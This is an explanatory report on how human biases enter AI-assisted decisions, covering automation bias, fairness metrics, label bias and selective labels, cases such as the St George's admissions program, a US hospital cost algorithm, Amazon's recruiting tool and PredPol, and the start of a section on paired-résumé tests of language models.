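# How human biases enter AI-assisted decisions and how to measure them

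## What bias means and where people enter an AI-assisted decision

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer model produces a score, ranking or recommendation about someone, and a person makes or approves the final choice. Employers use this process to decide whom to interview, judges whom to release before trial, banks whom to lend to, and public agencies who qualifies for housing assistance or unemployment benefits. The model is meant to provide speed and consistency, and the person to provide judgment and take responsibility. Human bias can enter when people produce the records the model learns from, when they choose what it should predict, and when they decide what to do with its output.

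In this report, the *human-AI decision system* consists of the model, the data it learned from, its display and the person who makes the final decision. The *operator* is the person, such as a recruiter, judge, caseworker or doctor, who sees the AI's recommendation and makes or approves the decision.

### Three senses of "bias"

Statisticians, lawyers and psychologists use the word "bias" to mean different things. *AI bias* (Poama and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) offers a definition broad enough to cover all of them. It defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness, where the norm varies from one use of the word to another.

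In statistics, the norm is accuracy. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts bias, which pushes results the same way every time, with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out on average. A bathroom scale that adds a kilo to each reading is biased in this sense, but it isn't unfair.

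In law and everyday speech, the norm is equal treatment. US courts recognise two ways of breaching it. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a group, and it requires no ill will.

Psychologists use "bias" for mental shortcuts that lead people away from the evidence. The most important one here is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or to miss what the system fails to flag. It is an old finding, familiar from aviation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing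 those systems to "remain aware" of it. Schwartz and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough, since biases of this kind are mostly unconscious.

A mental shortcut can turn into unfair treatment. Suppose a firm trains a hiring model on its managers' past ratings of staff, and those managers rated women lower than men who did the same work. A woman with ten years of relevant experience applies, and the model gives her a low score. The recruiter has her CV open, and it contains enough to show that the score is wrong. But he has forty more applications to review and the screen shows "not recommended", so he rejects her. He may hold no prejudice against women, but his automation bias has led him to act on the managers' prejudice.

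Whether the model is statistically biased depends on what its predictions are compared with. They may match the managers' ratings on average for both sexes, but they underestimate women when compared with the work people actually did. The recruiter's shortcut of deferring to the model need not disadvantage any group. If the model's mistakes had fallen evenly on men and women, his decisions would have been careless without favouring either.

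Too little trust can also do harm. *Algorithm aversion* means giving a machine's advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. Poama and Fosch-Villaronga describe hiring managers who believe they are better recruiters than the software and *override* it, meaning they depart from its recommendations. These managers can end up with discriminatory hiring patterns they never intended.

### The decision chain

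The rejected applicant met the results of choices that several people had made at different times, most of them long before she applied.

Someone first has to decide what the model should predict. Personnel databases don't record who is a "good employee", so a manager or developer picks a recorded quantity as a stand-in, known as a *proxy target*. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a firm that picks punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic jams and train delays will make them late more often, which will count against them even if they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

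A model learns from recorded answers called *labels*, often created by people who have never heard of the model, such as supervisors filling in appraisal forms, police officers making arrests, and doctors writing prescriptions. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, note that developers use arrests as a stand-in for crime and prescribed pain medication as a stand-in for pain. They also explain why more data may not help. In their example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and it improves after she collects more pictures of women. A colleague whose model rates too few women as suitable for a job also collects more data on women, but his model does not improve. The extra pictures helped her because her data had included too few women, whereas his labels were human ratings of candidates,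 and further ratings from the same raters contained the same error, which is an instance of label bias.

Developers then train the model. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish the "screener", the program that scores each applicant, from the "trainer", the program that builds the screener from past data. They expect human bias to enter when people choose what the trainer optimises, which facts about applicants it may use and whose records it is given. Some of these choices have counterintuitive effects. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for pupils of one race, removing race from the data would leave that bias in place, because only a model with access to race can detect that those pupils go on to earn better grades than their letters suggest. Language models involve another group of people, the raters and rule-writers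 who tune the model in *post-training*.

A designer or the employer also decides what the operator will see. The model's raw output may be a probability, and someone sets the cut-off that turns it into a yes or a no. Someone else may decide how the list is ordered, or whether the operator sees the advice before forming a view. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, shows recruiters a list of recommended candidates before they search the CV database themselves, and masks names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in the search results.

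The operator accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Suresh and Guttag observe that a judge may read a risk score in ways its developers never anticipated. The employer also influences the operator's choice, because it sets the workload and picks the staff. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a warning that people who lack the time, context or skills to make a proper decision will "rubber stamp" the computer's. Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the AI Act. Automation bias arises partly from motivation and working conditions, which the organisation using the system controls, but the Act gives the duty to enable awareness of that bias to the company that supplies the system.

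Candidates and the people who decide what data to log also shape the outcome. Across 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, Jobindex recruiters contacted candidates 1,348,916 times. About 15% of those candidates responded positively, 14% responded negatively and the rest did not respond. Jobindex logs these responses but does not learn whom the employers eventually hired. It trained its recommendation model on feedback of this kind, using candidates' replies as labels, so whoever decides what to log also decides part of what the next model learns from. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a similar cycle in document labelling, in which an AI system suggests labels, human annotators start their review from those suggestions, and the corrected set becomes training data for later systems.

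### Early classifications

*Bias in Computer Systems* (Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, 1996) divided bias into three types by when it arises, well before machine learning became common in hiring or the courts. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and attitudes that predate the system. Technical bias comes from the system's constraints and design. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when the users differ from those the designers expected.

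The 2022 NIST publication by Schwartz and colleagues sorts biases by cause instead. Systemic bias results from institutions' procedures and norms, and can persist even when everyone follows the rules. Statistical and computational bias results from unrepresentative samples or from errors in data and modelling. Human bias covers systematic errors in thought, and Schwartz and colleagues place it throughout the life of a system, among the people who commission and build it as well as those who use it. The NIST scheme is better for describing the operator's biases. A recruiter's automation bias counts as "emergent" in the 1996 scheme because it appears in use, but the tendency behind it is much older than the software.

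### Three measures of unequal treatment

These categories don't measure how large a bias is, so auditors compare the decisions that two groups receive. Suppose a model marks 100 applicants from each of two groups as "recommended" or "not recommended", and an employer follows it every time. Suppose also that everyone later learns which applicants were able to do the job, which real employers rarely know.

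| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Able to do the job (the base rate) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Recommended | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Able, among those recommended | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Able, among those not recommended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Able applicants turned down | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Unable applicants recommended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

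The *selection-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in the share who receive the favourable decision. Here it is 30 percentage points. US enforcement agencies generally look at the ratio of the two rates. Under the "four-fifths rule", they treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio here is 40%. Neither the gap nor the ratio accounts for who was able to do the job, so Kaya and Bogers use a conditional version, which compares men and women with qualifications held constant. Among the able applicants in the table, the model recommended 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B, a ratio of about 63%.

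The *error-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in how often people with the same true outcome get the wrong decision. An able applicant has a 50% chance of rejection in Group B and a 20% chance in Group A. The gap reverses among applicants who could not do the job. The model wrongly recommends 20% of them in Group A and 6% in Group B.

*Calibration* means that a given score corresponds to the same chance of an outcome in each group. The recommendations in the table are exactly calibrated, since in each group 80% of applicants marked "recommended" can do the job, as can 20% of those marked "not recommended".

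So the same model passes one test and fails another, and better engineering would not necessarily resolve the conflict. If a score stands for the same chance in both groups, the group with the lower base rate will have more of its members in the low band, including able ones. Equalising the error rates would mean moving people between bands until the same score stood for different chances in the two groups.

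Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, puts this in one equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the share of recommended people who are able, FNR the share of able people turned down, and FPR the share of unable people recommended. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For Group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, and for Group B 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 6%. If PPV is the same in both groups and p differs, FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores with any number of values. Calibration and balanced errors can both hold only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Their theorem applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including by a human judge.

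A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, prompted both papers. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of the tool replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the error rates differed, as they had to because recorded reoffending was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants.

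Which measure should count is a moral question, and people still disagree about it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Calibration and the error-rate gap also have a practical weakness, because both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In criminal justice, that outcome is usually a new arrest. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can look well calibrated and still overstate that group's risk. Because the selection-rate gap does not depend on recorded outcomes, it avoids this problem but cannot distinguish a biased decision from a real difference between applicants.

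### Is human bias "already built in"?

People who object to AI-assisted decisions often say that human bias is already built in. This objection combines four claims, any of which can be true when the others are false.

- **The model carries it.** The recommendations disadvantage a group before any operator has seen them.
- **The operator passes it on.** Operators follow those recommendations even when they have evidence to the contrary.
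- **The operator adds to it.** Through overrides, or through the choice of which advice to follow, operators make the gap wider than the model alone would.
- **The result feeds back.** The decisions enter the records, or alter people's own judgment, and so bias later decisions.

An early case at St George's, a London medical school, supports the claim about the model. A member of staff wrote a program to screen applicants for interview and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. The program marked down women and people with non-European names. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, described it as "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Yet a model can learn from human records and still leave a disadvantaged group better off.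 Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite an analysis of pre-trial release in New York, in which ranking defendants by predicted risk would have allowed judges to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and black and Hispanic defendants would have benefited most. That figure is a calculation of what was possible in principle, and it assumes that judges would follow the ranking.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, warns that a person who oversees a biased hiring algorithm may "perpetuate or even exacerbate" the bias. An operator can perpetuate bias simply by deferring to the algorithm, but has to contribute something to make it worse. In the Jobindex data, however, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters working alone produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the model's, and that recruiters who looked at the model's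 list first and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists. The recruiters decided job by job whether to consult the recommendations, often according to how hard the job seemed to fill, so some of the difference may come from the kind of job. Even so, the result shows that an operator's contribution isn't harmful by definition.

Feedback is the hardest of the four to observe. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of police who pay extra attention to an immigrant neighbourhood where crime is average. They register more crime there than elsewhere, so a model that learns from their records recommends more patrols. Those patrols then register more crime again. An auditor who examined the model once would find that its predictions matched the records. To detect the loop, the auditor would have to follow the data through several rounds or find a measure of crime that does not depend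 on where the police patrol.

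## How past human decisions become training data

The decisions of the doctors, managers and police officers who supply a model's labels can distort what it learns in three ways. The developer may choose a proxy target that depends on how people were treated, as when a hospital predicts what it will spend on patients instead of how ill they are. The label may itself be a person's judgement, such as a selection panel's grading of an applicant. Or the outcome may be recorded only for the people whom an earlier decision-maker released, hired, searched or treated, a problem called *selective labels*. Each can produce *label bias*, which is error in the labels that differs between groups.

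### An accurate model of inaccurate records

Suppose a health service wants to find people who need extra support. It serves two groups of 1,000 people, and 30% of each group need the support. Doctors record a need when they notice it, but people in the second group visit doctors less often, so the records include 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
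|---|---|---|
| People who need support | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Cases in the records | 270 (27%) | 180 (18%) |
| Average prediction of a model that fits the records perfectly | 27% | 18% |
| Gap between prediction and records | none | none |
| Gap between prediction and true need | 3 points too low | 12 points too low |

The developer tests the model in the usual way, by comparing its predictions with records held back from training. The model passes because the same doctors produced both the training and test records, and it would pass a calibration check for the same reason. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) includes this problem in its definition of label bias, which covers the labels used for both training and testing.

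The error matters once the service sets a cut-off. Suppose it offers support to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and within each group the records miss the same share of cases at every level of risk. A person in the first group qualifies with a true risk of about 22%, while someone in the second group needs 33%. If doctors had missed a quarter of the cases in both groups, the predictions would still have been too low, but neither group would have lost places to the other.

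### Why deleting the race or gender field does not fix it

An obvious remedy is to delete the field that records each person's group. This would equalise the predictions if nothing else in the data differed between the groups. The model would then give both groups an average of 22.5%, which is too low by the same amount for each.

In practice, other fields do differ between the groups. Suppose 90% of the second group live east of a river and 90% of the first group live west of it. True need is 30% on both sides, but the recorded rates are 18.9% in the east and 26.1% in the west, and a model given only the address will learn those rates. Its average prediction is 25.4% for the first group and 19.6% for the second. Deleting the group field has narrowed the gap from nine points to just under six points, and every further clue to group membership widens it again. Deletion also makes the error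 harder to correct, as in the earlier example of teachers' recommendation letters, because the service can no longer adjust the scores by group.

Real documents contain many clues to a person's gender. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They converted each application's essays, CV, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a text, and left out the gender field. They then trained a model to predict gender from the embeddings. Its AUC was 99.6%, which means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, the model would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%. When the researchers also neutralised names, pronouns and other gendered words before making the embeddings,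 the AUC was still 81.3%.

They went on to show how a model turns such clues into bias. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated those scores as the truth. They then corrupted the scores on purpose, adding an average of *b* points for men and subtracting the same for women. A model trained on the corrupted scores cannot see gender, so it gives each application a bonus that depends on how male it looks. For two versions of the same application, one edited to read as a man's and the other as a woman's, the expected gap in predicted score is

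gap = baseline gap + 2*b* × (difference in the probability of being male).

The baseline gap is the gap that a model trained on the uncorrupted scores would show. The last term was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, so almost all the injected bias passed into the model. At *b* = 2.5, hardly any women remained in the top fifth of the model's ranking.

How much label bias affects a model depends partly on how easily the model can infer a person's group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets by altering the training data and leaving the test data intact. In one dataset, commonly used to predict who earns over $50,000, gender is easy to infer from the other fields. With unaltered training data, the model correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. Relabelling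 a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the gap to 21 points, and removing every woman from the training data produced the same gap. In an employment dataset where ethnicity is hard to infer from the other fields, relabelling every employed person in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 5 to 9 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised missing data about minorities and paid too little attention to wrong labels. They add that when label bias is mild, it may be better to leave a group out of the training data. Their evidence for this is weak, because in most of the datasets the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

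Isley and colleagues instead propose choosing what goes into the model rather than trying to strip gender out. They worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 specific measures, such as past coursework and work experience, and had a language model score every application on them. Models trained on these measures gave almost the same results for the male and female versions of an application. The method is laborious, and it does not protect against every kind of label bias. The researchers simulated scores that favoured applicants with economics, business and engineering degrees, most of whom were men. The quality of the admitted class fell as the favouritism grew, because degree subject was a legitimate item on the list.

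### Health cost in place of illness

The best-documented case of a bad proxy target comes from American hospitals. Many run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

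Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these systems. Unlike most outside auditors, they could see the model's inputs, its scores, the quantity it was built to predict and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

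The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and it did this well for both races. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

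The two results fit together because hospitals spend less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive black patients. Their data do not show how much each contributes, so the whole $1,801 should not be attributed to doctors' prejudice. An audit that only compared average scores would have missed the problem. Black patients in the sample were considerably sicker than white patients, so on average they had higher costs and slightly higher scores.

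To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

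| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though a developer could defend any of these targets and the models perform fairly similarly on the usual measures of prediction.

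The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

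Doctors decided on most enrolments and could have corrected the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were black. Drawing patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients in each band who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The analysis assumes, as the health systems did, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. It also counts only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If black patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, the true gap in health is wider than the one the researchers measured.

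### The admissions program at St George's

The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London predicted the decisions of the school's own selectors, as the school had asked, whereas the hospital software predicted cost when its users wanted to know about illness. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the admissions program to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to the 1988 editorial in the AI Incident Database, the program was doing all the initial screening of applicants by 1982. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

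In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to walk past an administrator who was using the program. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The administrator told him that the program penalised non-white applicants much more heavily than women. He said he had known this for years and had raised it internally in 1984, but his line manager had told him to keep it confidential. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong.

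Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year because of their sex or racial origin. The government told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St George's medical school*, 1988). The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

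The case is good evidence that a program can inherit its makers' prejudice, but the 90–95% correlation mentioned in the previous section means the program could have been somewhat more or less biased than the panel. The case also does not show that selectors without a program were fairer. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. According to the editorial, such percentages mean little without knowing who applied. The schools could not know this because the form had no question about racial origin, so the Commission recommended adding one.

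The program made the discrimination easier to prove because Collier could change two entries and see the score go from 19 to 37. Nobody could have run that experiment on a human panel that had already read the application.

### What is known about Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the most cited example of AI that learned from biased hiring, but it is much less well documented than that suggests. The account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

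An Amazon team in Edinburgh reportedly began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. It created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them on patterns in CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon edited the programs to treat the known terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not pick up bias from other terms. It disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to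 random.

It is unclear whether the tool affected anyone's application. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin gives no error rates or count of women who lost out, and does not specify which recorded outcome the models learned to predict. The labels could have been past hiring decisions, later performance or something else.

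That gap matters for the usual explanation, which is that the tool copied the prejudice of Amazon's past recruiters. Isley and colleagues offer another explanation. If a model has no data on a trait that matters for the job and is more common in one sex, it will use signs of gender as a substitute, even when the labels are fair. This happened in their own admissions data. Before they corrupted any scores, their model rated the male version of an application about 0.6 points below the female version. Yet the admissions officers' scores showed no significant difference between men and women once the researchers accounted for the 396 measures. The model had acquired a bias that was apparently absent from the human decisions. The same thing may have happened at Amazon, but the published facts are not enough to tell.

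### Outcomes that exist only for some people

Courts that use a model to advise on bail want to know whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss a hearing if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that a court can observe this only for defendants a judge released. Employers have the same difficulty with applicants they rejected, and doctors with patients they never tested.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants whose files look identical. The judge also notices things that are not in the files, such as whether relatives have come to court, and releases 60 of the defendants. Six of those 60 (10%) reoffend. If 16 of the 40 in jail (40%) would have reoffended had they been released, the true rate for this kind of file is 22%, but a model trained only on the released defendants will predict 10%. Testing the model on other released defendants will appear to confirm that figure.

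The resulting bias can favor or disadvantage a group that was treated strictly in the past. If judges release black defendants only when they seem exceptionally safe, the black defendants with recorded outcomes will be an unusually safe group. A model trained on those outcomes may underestimate the risk of black defendants in general. Unequal arrest rates, discussed in the previous section, can lead a model to overestimate it. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model trained on a harsh institution's records will overestimate the risk of the people that institution treated harshly.

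Estimators that use differences between lenient and strict judges can recover some of the missing information. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here, and proposes filling some gaps with the experts' decisions in cases where they consistently agree. This assumes that the experts are right when they agree, so a prejudice they share would end up in the labels.

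Missing data is harder to detect in police records than in court records. A court knows that it has no outcome for a jailed defendant, but when officers do not patrol a street, the drug offences there go unrecorded and the street looks free of crime in the data.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, measured the effect in Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey on drug use with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each small area. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But in police records from 2010, the mostly non-white and poor neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

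The researchers then fed the police data into an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sells crime-prediction software, and recorded where it would have sent officers each day in 2011. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. Estimated drug use was roughly equal among black and white residents, but black residents would still have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. In a second simulation, the researchers added crimes discovered on the extra patrols to the data, and the predictions became more concentrated on the same areas.

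In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Others objected that people do not always take drugs where they live. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings. It also says that the study's argument applies to any model trained on uncorrected police records.

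The study is therefore strong evidence that drug records misrepresent drug use, and that a model can reproduce the distortion without using race as an input. It is less informative about burglary or car theft, which victims often report themselves. Reporting rates can also differ between neighbourhoods, but the Oakland figures do not measure this difference.

### Ways to detect label bias

Checking a model against its own records cannot reveal label bias, so an auditor needs information from elsewhere. The most convincing method is to compare the labels with an outcome that the suspect judgement did not influence. Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with blood tests, and Lum and Isaac compared arrests with a health survey. In the health service example, examining a random sample of people would show that 30% of each group is in need, which would expose the error.

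This method assumes that the second measure is accurate, or at least that its errors do not follow the same pattern as the first measure's. Blood test results exist only for patients whom a doctor has tested, and some people hide drug use in surveys. Lum and Isaac accept that risk because, they argue, people have much more reason to hide drug use from the police than from health researchers.

When no independent outcome exists, an organisation can have people relabel a sample of cases without knowing each person's group. If the new labels favour the second group more than the old ones did, knowledge of the group probably influenced the original decisions. This comparison works only if removing names and pronouns hides the group. The 81.3% result for edited applications puts that in doubt, at least when a model reads them. The files must also be fair, because a blind reviewer who reads a lukewarm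 reference from a prejudiced teacher will copy the teacher's bias. Blind review would not help in the health example, because the missing cases are people who never saw a doctor and so have no file to review.

Some researchers look for signs of label bias within the records. Ceccon and colleagues train a model and check whether it separates positive from negative cases less well in the disadvantaged group, as expected if many of that group's "negatives" are really missed positives. The same pattern would appear if outcomes in that group were harder to predict. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) starts from test cases that the model gets wrong and traces which training examples contributed most to the mistakes, since those examples may be mislabeled. The method finds mistakes by comparing the model's predictions with test labels, so it needs some labels that are already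 trustworthy.

Some labels can't be checked against an independent fact. Whether a comment is insulting or a joke is sexist depends partly on who reads it. Companies pay people known as annotators to label such texts, and usually keep only the majority's answer. If four annotators call a comment harmless and a fifth, the only one who belongs to the group it targets, calls it abusive, the training data will record only "harmless" and the model can't learn from the disagreement. The same problem affects language models, because developers tune them with human ratings.

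Recent studies confirm that labels vary with annotators' identities, but not always in the same direction. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that ethnicity was linked to polarised labels in all but one of the datasets it examined. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators who belonged to the group a text targeted with annotators who did not. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic. Outsiders' labels can therefore overstate harm as well as miss it.

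Demographics are still a poor predictor of how any one person will label an item. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, leaving at most 8% for demographics and everything else, even though the odds that a black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, attributes some disagreement to inconsistency, citing evidence that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time.

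A developer can train a model to predict how different annotators would label the same text, instead of taking a majority vote. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) does this for combinations of the annotator's group and the group the text targets, so that a moderator can prioritize the people at risk of harm. The approach needs enough annotators from each group, and they are often scarce. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two datasets in which each text has only about four or six annotators. The approach also assumes that members of a group have broadly similar views, which *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) disputes. Models that learn each annotator's habits avoid that assumption, but *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a finding that, for annotators not seen in training, they did no better than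 a model that used only the text.

When annotators disagree, an auditor can tell that the label depends on who supplied it, but not whose label is right. Agreement can also mislead, because annotators who share a prejudice will produce consistent labels.

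## How human attitudes reach language models and how résumé tests detect them

The models in the previous section learned from one institution's records, such as a medical school's ratings of its applicants. An employer can now screen CVs without training a model on its own records, by giving them to a general-purpose language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many firms and public agencies do this without adapting the model, though few disclose it. Such a model hasn't been trained on the employer's past decisions, but it can still acquire human attitudes from the text it learned to predict and from the people who tuned it afterwards.

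### Pretraining and post-training

Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Nobody labels this text for hiring, but it contains the writers' associations. If the writers usually call an engineer "he", a model that predicts their text accurately will do the same.

The result is a *base model*, which can continue a text but is bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They also ask human raters which of two answers is better, and often train a separate *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during further training, so the raters' preferences affect far more answers than they ever read. Developers also write rules, for instance that the assistant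 should not treat people differently because of their race.

Raters and rule-writers may penalise a prejudice that is common in web text, so the two inputs can push in opposite directions. Raters and rule-writers may also pay more attention to some prejudices than to others. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, examined 110,295 examples from the post-training safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data. Disability came up almost as often as gender or race (4.6% of examples, against 5.8% and 5.1%), but examples that argued for disabled people's equality were 34% rarer than the equivalent for gender and 40% rarer than for race.

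### How the paired-résumé test works

In a *paired-résumé test*, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to race or gender and compare the decisions. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In the best-known early experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names.

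Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the test on language models. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white name. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one profile at a time, and had it answer "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a telephone interview.

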